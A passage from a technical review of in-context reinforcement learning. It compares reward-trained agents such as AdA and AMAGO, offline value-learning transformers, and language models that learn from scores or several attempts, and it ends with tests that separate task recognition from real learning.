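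AdA receives the number of remaining episodes as an input, so it could explore more freely when it has more of them, but its first-episode scores were the same whether it had one episode or eight. This is some evidence against the idea that summing reward over episodes produces deliberate exploration. Bauer and colleagues suggest that behaving the same way in both cases may be the best policy in XLand, or that discounting made the agent short-sighted. AdA clearly experiments and then uses what it finds, but it apparently doesn't plan its experiments around the number of episodes left.

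### How AdA's adaptation changed with scale

Bauer and colleagues varied four things separately. The transformer's depth stayed at six layers throughout, and they changed its size by widening it.

| What they varied | Values | Effect on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer parameters | Seven sizes from 6 million to 265 million | Scores rose with size, more steeply when the agent had more episodes |
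| Memory | 600, 1,800, 3,000 and 4,200 steps | Scores rose with memory, again more steeply with more episodes |
| Number of training tasks | 200 million and 25 billion | The larger pool gave higher scores, with a wider gap for a 75M transformer than for a 23M one |
| Variety of worlds | One empty room and 4,000 different worlds | In the empty room, scores fell beyond 42M parameters; with many worlds they rose up to 75M, the largest size compared |

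For network size and memory, the results formed roughly straight lines when Bauer and colleagues plotted log x against −log(1 − y), where x is the size or memory length and y is the score. A straight line with slope b on those axes means that

1 − y = c · x^(−b)

for some constant c. The quantity 1 − y is the shortfall from the fine-tuned copy, so each doubling of x removes the same fraction of what remains. This has the same form as the language-model laws, with the shortfall in place of the loss. It is also a relation between size and return on unfamiliar tasks, after adaptation from a cold start, which is what a scaling law for in-context agents needs to describe. The steeper slopes with more episodes suggest that larger networks improve adaptation and not only first attempts.

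The evidence is much thinner than for language models. The models range from 6 million to 265 million parameters, a 44-fold increase. That is less than two orders of magnitude, although Bauer and colleagues describe it as two to three. The points do not lie exactly on a line, the training runs had not converged, and each comparison used a single random seed. Bauer and colleagues also did not use the trend to forecast a larger run. They compared only two task pool sizes, which is enough to show that more tasks help but not how the benefit grows. The score is another weak point because it depends on how well one particular agent did after fine-tuning, and it can exceed 1.

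Scores after five episodes kept rising as memory grew from 1,800 to 4,200 steps, even though five episodes last at most 1,500 steps. This is probably because the transformer caches its internal activations for a few hundred steps, and information from further back can reach it only by passing through several layers. A memory of 1,800 steps is a cache of 300 steps multiplied by six layers. The network apparently makes better use of information it can look up directly.

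Agents trained on up to six episodes stopped improving after about 13 episodes. Bauer and colleagues then trained agents on up to 24 episodes. They also extended the transformer's memory to 7,200 time steps by letting it attend to only some of the steps, each summarised by a small recurrent network. The new agents kept adapting over more than 30 minutes of play, but extending the memory without the longer training brought no benefit.

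A transformer with 265 million parameters did much worse than one with 23 million when both trained on reward from scratch. It overtook the smaller one only when Bauer and colleagues had it imitate a trained 23M teacher for the first 4 billion steps (distillation). Every model in the size comparison had a 23M teacher, so the trend might not hold for reward training without an initial imitation phase.

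With computation fixed at 2 × 10^20 operations, a model of about 57 million parameters scored best, and larger models scored lower because they completed fewer steps. Inefficient software may be part of the reason. From the smallest model to the largest, the computation needed to choose an action rose 37-fold, while that needed for a learning step rose less than fourfold. When Bauer and colleagues counted only the learning steps, larger models still did better, though by less than in the original comparison. Longer memory also helped when total computation was fixed.

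### AMAGO: learning from stored experience

The original RL² trains on-policy, so each batch of experience is out of date once it has been used to update the policy. An off-policy method stores old episodes and learns from them repeatedly. *AMAGO* (Grigsby, Fan and Zhu, 2023) aims to make off-policy training work for a transformer whose context covers everything the agent has done on a task. AMAGO is open source, while the environment used for AdA, a closely related system, is not public.

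AMAGO has two outputs on top of one transformer. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates Q(h_t, a_t), the discounted reward to expect after taking action a_t given the history summarised in h_t. The critic learns by comparing its estimate with a target,

y_t = r_t + γ · Q(h_{t+1}, a′)

where a′ is the action the current policy would take next. This works on stored data because it doesn't matter which policy produced a_t. The actor then learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly.

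Earlier systems usually used separate sequence models for the actor and the critic because training a shared one was unstable. Running two models over long contexts took a lot of compute. Grigsby and colleagues trained a single shared transformer by preventing the actor's loss from changing the critic, since the actor could otherwise lower its loss by inflating the critic's value estimates. They also modified the transformer's attention layers, because agents tend to learn to recall a few specific moments, which can push attention scores to extremes that make training collapse.

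Another obstacle was the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, rewards more than about 100 steps away hardly matter. That horizon is too short for an agent that needs to explore in one episode and benefit several episodes later. AMAGO learns values for many discount factors at once and chooses actions using one of at least 0.999, which extends its horizon to about 1,000 steps or more.

On Dark Key-to-Door, AMAGO adapted several thousand steps sooner than Grigsby and colleagues' version of Algorithm Distillation, which adapts at a speed that depends on the learning histories in its training data. This is direct evidence for training on reward, though it comes from a single small environment. AMAGO also did well on POPGym, a set of memory tests. In nine environments that demand precise recall, its average normalised score was 0.999, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier recurrent agent. It also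 solved a maze that requires remembering the first of 10,000 steps, although recalling one clue isn't the same as learning a task. On a set of robot tasks, longer contexts slightly lowered success on held-out goals, and Grigsby and colleagues think overfitting may be the cause.

Stored experience also helps when rewards are rare. If AMAGO is told to make a pickaxe but only collects wood, it can relabel the episode as a success at collecting wood and train on it again. In Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft, this relabeling let the agent learn long sequences of goals that it would almost never have completed by chance.

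### AMAGO-2: rewards of different sizes

A general agent has to train on tasks whose rewards differ widely in scale. Suppose typical returns are 10 in one game and 1,000 in another. If the critic's estimates are off by 10%, it has a squared-error loss of 1 in the first game and 10,000 in the second, so the second game dominates training. Designers can rescale each task's rewards by hand, but this requires labeling every task, and an agent meant for unfamiliar tasks cannot rely on such labels.

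Grigsby, Sasek and colleagues (2024), in *AMAGO-2*, replaced both losses with versions that depend much less on scale. The critic no longer outputs one number. It spreads probability over a fixed row of bins, spaced more widely for larger values, and learns to put the right amounts in the two bins nearest the target. If the bins stand at 2 and 3, a target of 2.3 means 70% on the lower and 30% on the upper. With w_b for these shares and p_b for the critic's probabilities, the losses are

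L_critic = − Σ_b w_b(y_t) · log p_b(h_t, a_t)

L_actor = − 1[ Q(h_t, a_t) > average Q of the current policy ] · log π(a_t | h_t)

The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the actor imitates only those actions from its own stored experience that the critic rates above the policy's average. Multiplying all rewards by 100 would not change which actions it imitates. Training on reward in this way is much like imitation, except that the agent improves its own examples as it trains.

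To test whether reward scale was the problem, Grigsby and colleagues trained one agent on five video games, then multiplied the rewards of the easiest by 100 and divided those of another by 10. With the standard losses, the agent still learned the easiest game but failed to improve at the other four. Rescaling the rewards hurt the agent far less with AMAGO-2's losses. Those losses also brought large gains on eight of ten Atari games with unadjusted scores. On the 45 training tasks of Meta-World, a robot-arm benchmark, AMAGO-2 had more than double the success rate of an earlier RL² agent after 100 million steps.

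These results mostly concern how well one network learns many training tasks. Grigsby and colleagues compared agents' first and second attempts at new levels in BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with written instructions. The first attempt improved the second in only a few of the 68 tasks. The researchers argue that adaptation emerges only with a very large variety of tasks, and that training on many tasks at once runs into difficulties well before that point. AMAGO-2 removes some of these difficulties, but it remains to be shown whether adaptation then improves as tasks are added.

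### Learning values from recorded play

AMAGO and AdA need to act while they train, but an agent can also learn values from an offline dataset. Suppose one recorded trajectory leads from the entrance of a maze to a junction and then to a dead end, while another leads from elsewhere through the same junction to the goal. Neither goes from the entrance to the goal. A value learner can use the second trajectory to learn that the junction is worth reaching, then pass this value back to the steps before the junction in the first. Researchers call this stitching, and it is the main way a model can do better than every trajectory in its data.

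Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Data to Strong Policy*, built this into in-context training. Their Q-Target Pretrained Transformer minimises the average of

( Q(x_t, a_t) − [ r_t + max_{a′} Q(x_{t+1}, a′) ] )²

where x_t is the current state together with all earlier transitions of the same task. Recorded actions are no longer labels to copy, only actions whose consequences the model can observe. At test time it takes the action with the highest estimated value and adds the result to its context.

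Because the history is part of x_t, these values include the benefit of finding things out. Take again the two equally likely bandits in which arm A pays with probability 0.8 or 0.2 and arm B pays with probability 0.5 in both. With two pulls to play, starting with B is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Starting with A also brings 0.5 on average, but it tells the player something. After a win, A pays again with probability 0.68, so the player stays. After a loss, A would pay with probability only 0.32, so the player switches to B. Wins and losses are equally likely, which makes starting with A worth

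0.5 + (0.68 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.09

A perfectly trained Decision-Pretrained Transformer chooses its first arm at random, whereas a model with exact values starts with A. The model with values could learn to start with A from records of random pulls, though imitating those records would only teach it to pull at random.

In experiments on linear bandits with 10 arms and 200 pulls, the Q-target model did better than a model that imitated the recorded actions, both with data from random pulls and with data from LinUCB. Its performance also stayed steady as the share of expert data fell, while the imitator's depended heavily on that share. In Dark Room, the model trained on random data reached an average reward of 14.5, but only 0.4 without any context, so it was clearly using its history. Because the imitator copied whatever actions the data contained, the comparison is weaker evidence about the Decision-Pretrained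 Transformer with its intended labels.

Taking a maximum over actions is risky with offline data. If the data contain no examples of an action, nothing corrects an overestimate of its value, and the maximum selects such overestimates. Lin, Xiong and colleagues found that a softened maximum reduced the harm but did not remove it.

Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by never asking about actions that are missing from the data. Their Scalable In-Context Q-Learning trains one transformer with three outputs: a policy π, action values Q and state values V. All three depend on a prompt β, which a separately trained model of the environment produces by compressing recent transitions. The losses are averages over the dataset of

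L_Q = ( r + γV(s′; β) − Q(s, a; β) )²

L_V = w · ( Q(s, a; β) − V(s; β) )², with w = ω if Q > V and 1 − ω otherwise

L_π = − exp( (Q − V) / λ ) · log π(a | s; β)

The constant ω lies between 0.5 and 1 and moves V towards the values of the better recorded actions. If a state has two equally common actions worth 0 and 1, the ordinary average is 0.5, but with ω = 0.9 the loss is lowest at V = 0.9. The policy loss is again an imitation loss, with more weight on actions worth more than V. If λ is 0.5, the better action in this example gets e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of the worse one.

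The following returns come from unseen tasks after training on data of mixed quality. Higher is better, including for negative scores. The columns on the right show the results when Liu and colleagues added value learning and the environment model, first separately and then together.

| Task | Algorithm Distillation | Decision-Pretrained Transformer | With value learning | With environment model | With both |
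|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm reaching a hidden target | 739 | 737 | 792 | 752 | 807 |
| Simulated cheetah matching a hidden speed | −67 | −78 | −56 | −64 | −35 |
| Simulated ant running in a hidden direction | 215 | 591 | 694 | 784 | 813 |

Value learning helped in every case, but it accounts for only part of the gain over imitation, and for the ant the environment model contributed more. The full method also did best on uniformly mediocre data, scoring 600 with the ant, against 184 for Algorithm Distillation and 174 for the Decision-Pretrained Transformer. A different method that adds Q-learning to Algorithm Distillation reached 500 on the same data, which makes it more likely that value learning itself is responsible for the improvement. Liu and colleagues expect their method to scale because it keeps an ordinary transformer and a policy loss close to supervised learning. That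 is reasonable, but these comparisons measure the effect of the training objective, not model size.

### The reply on stability, cost and simulators

Some of the best evidence for imitation comes from researchers who train on reward. When RL² fell short of the Gittins index on the hardest bandits, Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate records of the Gittins method, and the network then performed as well as the method itself. The network could therefore represent the better strategy, but reinforcement learning had failed to find it. AdA's largest model likewise needed a teacher to imitate before it could benefit from its size. An agent trained on reward may therefore never reach the level of a good source, even if an imitator may be unable to surpass it.

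In *AMAGO*, Grigsby and colleagues explain why training on reward is hard to scale. The dataset grows and changes as the agent learns, and the agent improves at an unpredictable rate, so engineers struggle to choose a network size or decide when to lower the learning rate. They often end up training a large network for too long on too little data. In imitation learning, the dataset and labels stay fixed, as they do when training a language model.

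Training on reward also takes considerable computation. Training AdA and its teacher occupied 64 of Google's TPUv3 chips for about five weeks, and AdA was still improving at the end. Imitation requires reinforcement learning too, because each learning history is a complete run of it, and Laskin and colleagues recorded 2,000 or more for each of their navigation environments. But those runs cover one task at a time, can proceed independently, and leave records that researchers can reuse for other models. A fair comparison would count the computation used to produce the records as well as to train the imitator.

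AdA's method also requires a simulator that can generate billions of tasks and in which failure costs nothing. For factories, hospitals or most work with physical robots, no such simulator exists, though records of past decisions may. Offline value learning avoids the need to act during training, but it places its own demands on the data. Lin, Xiong and colleagues prove a bound on how far their method falls short of optimal play, in which one term grows as

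√L · T² · n^(−1/4)

up to logarithmic factors. Here T is the number of steps, n is the number of recorded trajectories, and 1/L is the smallest probability with which the recorded policy produces any history and action that it can produce at all. With two levers pulled at random, any particular sequence of ten pulls has a probability of 1/1,024, even before counting which pulls paid, so L exceeds 1,000. Halving this term takes 16 times as much data. The bound that Lin, Bai and Mei proved for imitation needs only four times as much, although it measures the distance from the imitated target and not from optimal play.

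Expert data can also be a problem because it covers few alternatives to the expert's actions. In Dark Key-to-Door, where rewards are very rare, the Q-target model did poorly when trained only on expert trajectories. Value learning is therefore most useful with mediocre but varied data, while imitation is most useful with good data.

Imitation learning can also use value estimates without training on reward. In *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed that Algorithm Distillation can recover slowly after one bad episode. They measured the source's average return at many points in its training and labeled the transitions recorded at each point with that value. Their transformer learns to predict both the source's action and this average return. At test time, it adds its predicted return to the context as a running estimate of its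 own performance.

The addition raised the average return on unseen tasks in all six kinds of grid-world puzzle, though sometimes only slightly. In a door-unlocking puzzle, returns dropped by 5% or more between consecutive episodes 0.2% of the time, compared with 4.9% for plain Algorithm Distillation. When Zhang and colleagues trained the model to predict the figure but kept it out of the context, returns were lower. The model still learns its actions from the source, so the extra signal makes imitation steadier but doesn't give the model better actions to copy.

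## The case for starting from language models

A network trained from scratch on transitions has to learn what keys, doors and mazes are, whereas a language model has already read about them. A language model can also often pick up a pattern from a few worked examples in its prompt. Some researchers therefore see no need for separate action models. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* that training from scratch, or on a narrow range of trajectories, limits how well a model generalises to unseen tasks, and that a pretrained language model is a better base. A bolder claim is that ordinary language models can already do reinforcement learning in context, with no further training.

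### Scores in the prompt

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, tested the bolder claim with a simple loop. The model attempts a task, and a program adds the attempt and its numerical score, labeled "Reward", to the prompt. The model then tries again, with as many earlier attempts and scores in the prompt as the context can hold. In one version, an instruction in the prompt alternates between asking for an answer unlike any previous one and asking for an answer that would score higher. In another, the instruction lets the model choose between the two each time.

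One of the tasks was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Song and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 100 of these puzzles and 50 attempts at each. GPT-4.1 scored its own attempts by judging after each step whether 24 was still within reach, so it never learned for certain whether an answer was right. It solved 90% of the puzzles at least once with alternating instructions, and 84% when it chose for itself. Sampling independent answers and checking them against the truth solved 49%. Self-Refine and Reflexion, two methods in which the model writes criticism of its own attempts, solved 47% and 44%.

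The lead was smaller in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments that awards up to 100 points for completing subgoals. GPT-4.1 mini's best return averaged 88 with scores in the prompt, 83 with Self-Refine and 75 with independent attempts. Results on competition mathematics were mixed. Qwen3-32B solved 33% of problems from the Harvard–MIT tournament with scores in the prompt and 23% with Reflexion. With its reasoning mode on, it solved 80% of problems from the AIME, another competition, with scores in the prompt and 83% with Self-Refine. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model, putting scores in the prompt only matched the better of the two rival methods in both competitions.

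### Whether the reward causes the improvement

A model that improves over 50 attempts may be learning from its scores, but it may also just have had more chances, or be using what it already knew to polish earlier drafts. *Context Scaling* (Qiu, 2026) proposes attributing such gains by keeping the model and the computation per decision fixed and varying only the context. Independent sampling is a first step because it gives the model as many chances, and it did far worse in the Game of 24. But part of that gap may arise because Song and colleagues' prompt asks for new answers, while independent samples can repeat one another.

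They therefore ran a version that always prompted the model for a different answer and showed it no rewards. Its best scores were clearly lower, so variety alone does not explain the gain. Performance also dropped when they set every reward to zero or kept only the last three attempts. The zero-reward result is harder to interpret because a zero labels good attempts as failures. It shows that reward values affect the model's performance, but not how much true scores help compared with no scores.

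In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test. They put Qwen-3.5-9B through a similar loop on ScienceWorld and two sets of programming problems, where the score was the share of automated tests that a program passed. Some runs used true scores. Others used random scores, no scores, or flipped scores, which gave the best attempt the lowest score and so would mislead a model that learned from them. All four versions beat answering without any context, and by similar amounts. Flipped scores did slightly worse than true ones on the programming problems, and random scores did about as well as true ones.

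The runs also differed in the attempts they accumulated, so Kwon and colleagues repeated the comparison with six models, using the same five earlier attempts under every labelling. In 147 of the 360 pairs of a task and a model, the model did better with truly scored attempts in its context than with none. True scores beat both random and flipped scores in only 14 pairs.

This count somewhat overstates the case against reward, because a tie counts as evidence that reward made no difference. If the labels had no effect and ties never happened, true scores would still come first at least a third of the time by chance. They came first on only 14 of 147 problems, so ties were common, and some may have occurred on problems the model could solve under any labelling once it had seen a few drafts.

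Results on the programming problems suggest that the model mainly copies attempts from its context. With ten unscored attempts in the context, 34% of its programs matched one of them, compared with 16% when it saw none. Adding true scores reduced copies of the worst attempt from 3.1% of answers to 2.5% and raised copies of the best from 1.8% to 3.0%. Both changes are in the right direction, but moving the best attempt to the end of the prompt had a larger effect, raising its share to 13.2%. When Kwon and colleagues labelled every attempt a failure, about 27% of programs still matched one of them.

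The order of events inside an attempt hardly mattered either. Shuffling the lines of earlier programs left the average score at 0.24, while replacing them with programs for a different problem cut it to 0.12. The model seems to benefit from having relevant material in its context. In programming, an attempt contains no feedback apart from its score, so gains that remain without scores must come from prior knowledge. ScienceWorld records, however, include the environment's replies, such as a message that an action is impossible. A model could learn from those replies without any reward, and this would still be learning from experience.

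The best evidence that reward can matter comes from a task where prior knowledge is of limited use. Song and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended and asked it to reconstruct the abstracts. The score was the share of the real abstract's wording that appeared in the attempt. The best of 1,024 independent attempts averaged 0.44, Reflexion reached 0.46, and the loop with scores rose to 0.59 over 200 rounds. The scores are the only information in the context about which words are right. But they do not penalise extra words, so a model could also raise its score by writing more. A run with shuffled scores would show whether the model learned from the scores or just wrote more.

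Differences between the models may partly explain the disagreement. Kwon and colleagues tested open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and small commercial ones, none known to exceed 100 billion. Their prompts held at most ten earlier attempts, drawn at random, while Song and colleagues kept as many as would fit. Still, flipping the scores tests the role of reward more directly, and in these smaller models reward explains little of the improvement.

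### Bandits with misleading names

Bandit problems reduce the role of prior knowledge because a model's training text cannot reveal which arm gives the highest average reward. According to Song and colleagues, models in early studies from 2024 and 2025, including one by Krishnamurthy and colleagues and one called EVOLvE, often needed artificial help and still fell short of standard algorithms. One way to detect this problem is to count the runs in which a model never picks the best arm in the second half of play. *DORA Explorer* (2026), which follows Krishnamurthy and colleagues' set-up, uses this measure to test a method that moves the model from exploration to exploitation on a fixed schedule.

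*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, August 2026) tested three newer models on bandits with three arms that paid 75, 50 and 25 points. In the simplest version, each arm always paid the same amount, so one pull of each was enough to find the best. A program also tracked each arm's average. The arms had either meaningless names, such as "f4tjo5", or the names "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". In the helpful condition, these names matched the payouts, and in the misleading condition, the names of the best and worst arms were swapped.

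The table gives each model's regret, the points it lost by not always choosing the best arm, as a fraction of the most it could have lost. A regret of 0 means always pulling the best arm, and 1 means always pulling the worst. Ranges cover three framings of the task: a bandit, a choice between fields to farm, and clothing recommendation.

| Model | Meaningless names | Helpful ranks | Misleading ranks |
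|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15–0.16 | 0.00–0.03 | 0.71–0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29–0.47 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.79–1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13–0.15 | 0.17–0.27 |
| UCB, which ignores names | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

When the arms had meaningless names, two of the three models matched UCB. This is better than the older results would suggest, but the problem was very easy. With misleading names, OLMo sometimes pulled the worst arm on every turn, receiving 25 points each time and never trying an arm that gave 75. The rank labels mostly did not mislead Gemini, but its regret rose to 0.56 when the worst arm was named after clothing that suited the described user and climate.

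When Austin and colleagues made all the payouts negative, the models explored more, even though the differences between the arms were the same. The models apparently judged a number by whether it looked like a good score. Warning them that names might mislead usually reduced regret when the names did mislead and increased it when they were helpful. The prior knowledge that lets a language model skip exploration can also stop it from exploring when it needs to. Each condition had only ten runs. Stronger models may also do better, since none of those tested is among the strongest of 2026.

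Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, separated exploring from using what was learned. Their game has four buttons. One shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. A player samples buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, while some are temporarily unavailable, and then names the biased one. Sampling earns no reward, so this isn't a true bandit problem. Perfect play succeeds in 67.8% of games. People succeeded in about 61%, and the best language models did about as well.

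Reasoning at length before each choice reduced the models' loss from misreading evidence by an average of 10.9 percentage points, but reduced their loss from gathering poor evidence by only 3.0 points. Several models interpreted their samples at least as well as people did, but every model gathered samples less well than people. Longer reasoning may therefore only partly remedy weak exploration, which is one reason to train the models to explore.

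### Training a language model over several attempts

Lin, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with a method they call ORBIT. It uses the same objective as RL², reward summed over several episodes, but starts from a network that can already read the rules. The model plays each task three times, with the record of earlier episodes in its context, and its reward R is the number of episodes in which it succeeds. Partial progress earns nothing. For each task the program collects K = 4 such runs and compares each with the group's average:

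A_k = R_k − (1/K) Σ_j R_j

If four runs succeed 0, 1, 1 and 2 times, A is −1, 0, 0 and 1. The update, which doesn't need a critic to estimate values, makes the moves of the last run more likely and those of the first less likely.

Training covered five games: rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with fixed habits, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and a form of blackjack. The test games were a maze where the player sees only the neighbouring squares, and Mastermind, where the player deduces a hidden code from hints. The 8-billion-parameter model's success rates in the third episode were as follows.

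| Unseen game | Before training | Trained on single episodes | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 22% | 45% | 55% |
| Mastermind | 27% | 21% | 59% |

The comparison with single-episode training matters most here, because that model trained on the same games as the ORBIT model but was not rewarded for using earlier episodes. On Mastermind, only ORBIT improved on the original model. In the maze, most of the gain came with single-episode training, as did most of the increase in exploration. After failing once, the original model visited 1.6 new squares in its next attempt, the single-episode model 4.1 and the ORBIT model 4.7.

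The games in this experiment are "unseen" only in a limited sense. Mastermind's hints resemble Wordle's, though they give only how many digits are in the right place and how many are correct but misplaced, not which ones. Any language model has probably read about both games, so it mainly has to learn the particular code or maze in context. The code has three different digits from 1 to 6, which allows 120 possibilities, and the player gets nine guesses over the three episodes. Careful elimination needs fewer guesses than that, so a 59% success rate in the last episode means the model leaves much of the available information unused. ORBIT shows that reward in training can teach a model to use experience, but the information in these games comes mainly from hints and walls, so it remains open whether the trained model could learn from a score alone.

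Lin, Zhu and colleagues also compared models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Success rose with size, most in the third episode and only modestly in the first, where it could fall for the largest model. Size had also helped AdA more after several episodes. Averaged over the two games, the 14-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5.2, a much stronger general model from December 2025 that newer ones have since overtaken.

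The size comparison is weaker than it looks for two reasons. First, Lin, Zhu and colleagues chose each model's training checkpoint by its third-episode success on the test games, which inflates the results and probably affects the comparison with GPT-5.2 too. Second, three sizes over a 3.5-fold range are too few to establish a scaling formula, and the researchers did not use the smaller models to predict the largest model's performance.

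Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) provide a useful check on resampling in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*. They trained Qwen3-4B over three episodes with LaMer, a method in which the model writes a reflection after each failure and later rewards count for less. They trained a comparison model on the same number of episodes but treated each one as independent. Both models then had up to three attempts at new instances of the training games. The figures are the percentages of tasks solved.

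| Task | Independent training, one attempt | Independent training, three attempts | LaMer, one attempt | LaMer, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop, simulated online shopping | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

On Minesweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse than the comparison model on the first attempt but far better by the last, as we would expect if it used the first attempt to gather information. Extra attempts barely helped the comparison model, which had become so consistent that it tended to repeat itself, so part of LaMer's advantage could be that its attempts varied more. But LaMer's results also depended on what the context contained. On Sokoban, a version that kept only the raw record of past attempts solved 34.8% of puzzles, fewer than the comparison model, while a version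 that kept only the written reflections solved 56.4%. Kwon and colleagues' results suggest a reason, since the model copied past attempts when given the raw record but not when given written summaries.

LaMer also helped on types of task left out of training. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, Jiang and colleagues trained models to find, clean, heat and examine objects. LaMer's success rate was 81.0% on chores that required cooling an object and 50.2% on chores with two objects to move, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for independent training. These chores recombine familiar steps, so they test a modest kind of generalisation.

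Which episodes to reward is still an open question. ORBIT gives full credit to a run that succeeds only on its third attempt, while LaMer's default discount reduces the value of that success to 0.36 at the start of the run. *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rewards only the final episode, so earlier failures are not penalized. It targets games against other agents, where a player has to identify and exploit an opponent's weaknesses.

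### Control, speed and the length of the record

All these tasks suit text because their states fit in a few lines and their actions are words or grid positions. Many control problems suit it less well. Suppose a robot produces 20 joint readings at each step and each reading takes four tokens. Over an episode of 300 steps, the readings alone take 24,000 tokens, which is most of the ORBIT models' 32,768-token context. Lin, Zhu and colleagues already had to limit training to three episodes of at most ten moves each for lack of space. Written numbers are also an awkward way to represent small, continuous movements, and neither ORBIT nor LaMer has been tested on a task that depends on them.

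Speed is another obstacle. AdA's environment runs at 7.5 steps per second. A model that wrote 200 tokens of reasoning before each action would have to produce 1,500 tokens per second to keep up. Even in the button game, one small open model used roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens on the sampling rounds when it reasoned at length. Jiang and colleagues turned off Qwen3's reasoning mode to make training faster, but their method still took about twice as long as ordinary reinforcement learning because each episode had to wait for the one before.

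LaMer's reflections suggest a partial solution. The model writes them between episodes, when a delay may not matter, and they take up less of the context than a full record. But this would not help a robot that has to correct its grip within an episode. For now, the case for language models is much stronger for software, games and office tasks than for fast physical control.

### What this implies for models trained from scratch

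If trained language models can eventually master a wide range of unfamiliar tasks by trial and error, their success would show that a transformer with fixed weights can hold a general procedure for learning from experience. Separate action models would also be unnecessary wherever text is an adequate medium. This would support the broad hope behind in-context reinforcement learning, but it would not show that training on larger collections of transitions can produce the same ability.

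ORBIT trained for 100 updates on 64 runs each, with at most 30 moves per run, or fewer than 200,000 moves in total, while AdA trained for 100 billion steps. ORBIT needed so little data only because pretraining on text had already supplied most of what the model needed, including the idea of a hidden code and a tendency to rule out possibilities. A network trained only on transitions would have to learn the equivalent from its tasks. Comparing Qwen3 models of different sizes does not isolate the effect of size on learning, because larger language models also tend to know more.

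Language models' failures are no better a guide to models trained from scratch than their successes are. Misleading action names, for example, cannot affect a network whose actions have no names. The copying that Kwon and colleagues found does not imply that Algorithm Distillation or AdA ignores reward, and they explicitly exclude models trained for in-context reinforcement learning from their conclusions. In a bandit whose arms differ only in their payouts, a model trained from scratch can use only the rewards to identify the better arm. The closest comparison would give both kinds of model the same tasks, with meaningless names and rules that no text describes, and measure how much each improves from a cold start.

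## The case that the models recognise tasks and do not learn new ones

Suppose a network trains in rooms with three slot machines. In half of the rooms, the first machine pays on 70% of pulls and the second on 30%. In the other half, those rates are swapped. The third machine pays on 10% of pulls in every room. The network then enters a new room where the third machine pays on 90%. If it has learned to predict the best action perfectly in training, it only infers which of the two familiar kinds of room it is in. Wins on the third machine are equally unlikely in both kinds, so they don't help distinguish them. After 20 straight wins on the third machine, the network still divides its choices between the first two.

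On the sceptical view, a network trained for in-context reinforcement learning may only identify which task it faces. It trains on some tasks from a designed family, and most experiments test it on others from the same family. The averaging formula for the Decision-Pretrained Transformer describes exactly this kind of identification, because it gives no weight to a task that never occurred in training, whatever the evidence. Scale would then only add familiar tasks and make identification more reliable. Larger networks could even make the problem worse, because they can memorise more tasks and memorising lowers the training loss.

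### A test that separates recognition from learning

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) classify models by whether they improve as the context grows and whether they perform well on tasks outside their training. A model that has memorised its tasks does well on them immediately and doesn't improve. A model that identifies tasks improves, but only on tasks very similar to those in training. A general-purpose learner also improves on tasks that differ significantly from those in training.

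This leaves open how different a new task has to be. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Context and Diversity Matter*, give a more exact criterion for world models, which are networks that predict the next observation instead of choosing actions. They bound the prediction error in a new environment after T steps of context. For a recogniser, the bound is

(error from confusing the training environments) + (best-matching error)

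The first term eventually shrinks as 1/√T. The best-matching error is the error of whichever training environment resembles the new one most, and more context cannot reduce it. A learner that builds its predictions from the context alone has no such floor. With probability 1 − δ, its error is at most

√( 2 · O · S · A · log(4O/δ) ) / √T

where O, S and A are the numbers of possible observations, states and actions. Learning therefore has the advantage when there are many training environments and each is simple. Complex environments favour recognition, because a learner needs much more context to master them. The learner's bound is also very cautious: with 16 fully visible states, five actions and δ = 0.05, it applies only after about 224,000 steps.

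To apply the same idea to agents, researchers can run the best policy for each training task on the new task and record the highest return. A model that only recognises tasks should not do much better than this, though the limit is approximate because a mixture of policies can sometimes beat each of its parts. If a model with fixed weights starts with no experience of the new task and improves to well above the limit, it has learned something about that task. A simpler but weaker test is to check whether the model improves as much on new tasks as on training tasks.

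Wang, Chen and colleagues applied the criterion to cart-pole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole. They varied gravity, the masses of the cart and pole, and the pole's length. A world model trained on four versions had largest errors on 130 new versions that were close to the best-matching error. With more training versions, the largest errors fell further below it. The range of the training versions mattered as much as their number. A model trained on 8,000 versions from a narrow range did about as well as one trained on 16 from a wide range, and much worse than one trained on 8,000 from the wide range.

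They also trained models on 128 or 32,000 mazes, with the same total number of images. The 128-maze model predicted familiar mazes slightly better than the 32,000-maze model but new ones clearly worse, while the 32,000-maze model did almost equally well on both. Shuffling some of the observations in the context hurt the 32,000-maze model more, as one would expect if it relied more on what it had just seen. None of these models had to choose actions, so the results show that models can switch to learning but not that this extends to exploration.

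### Thresholds in supervised learning

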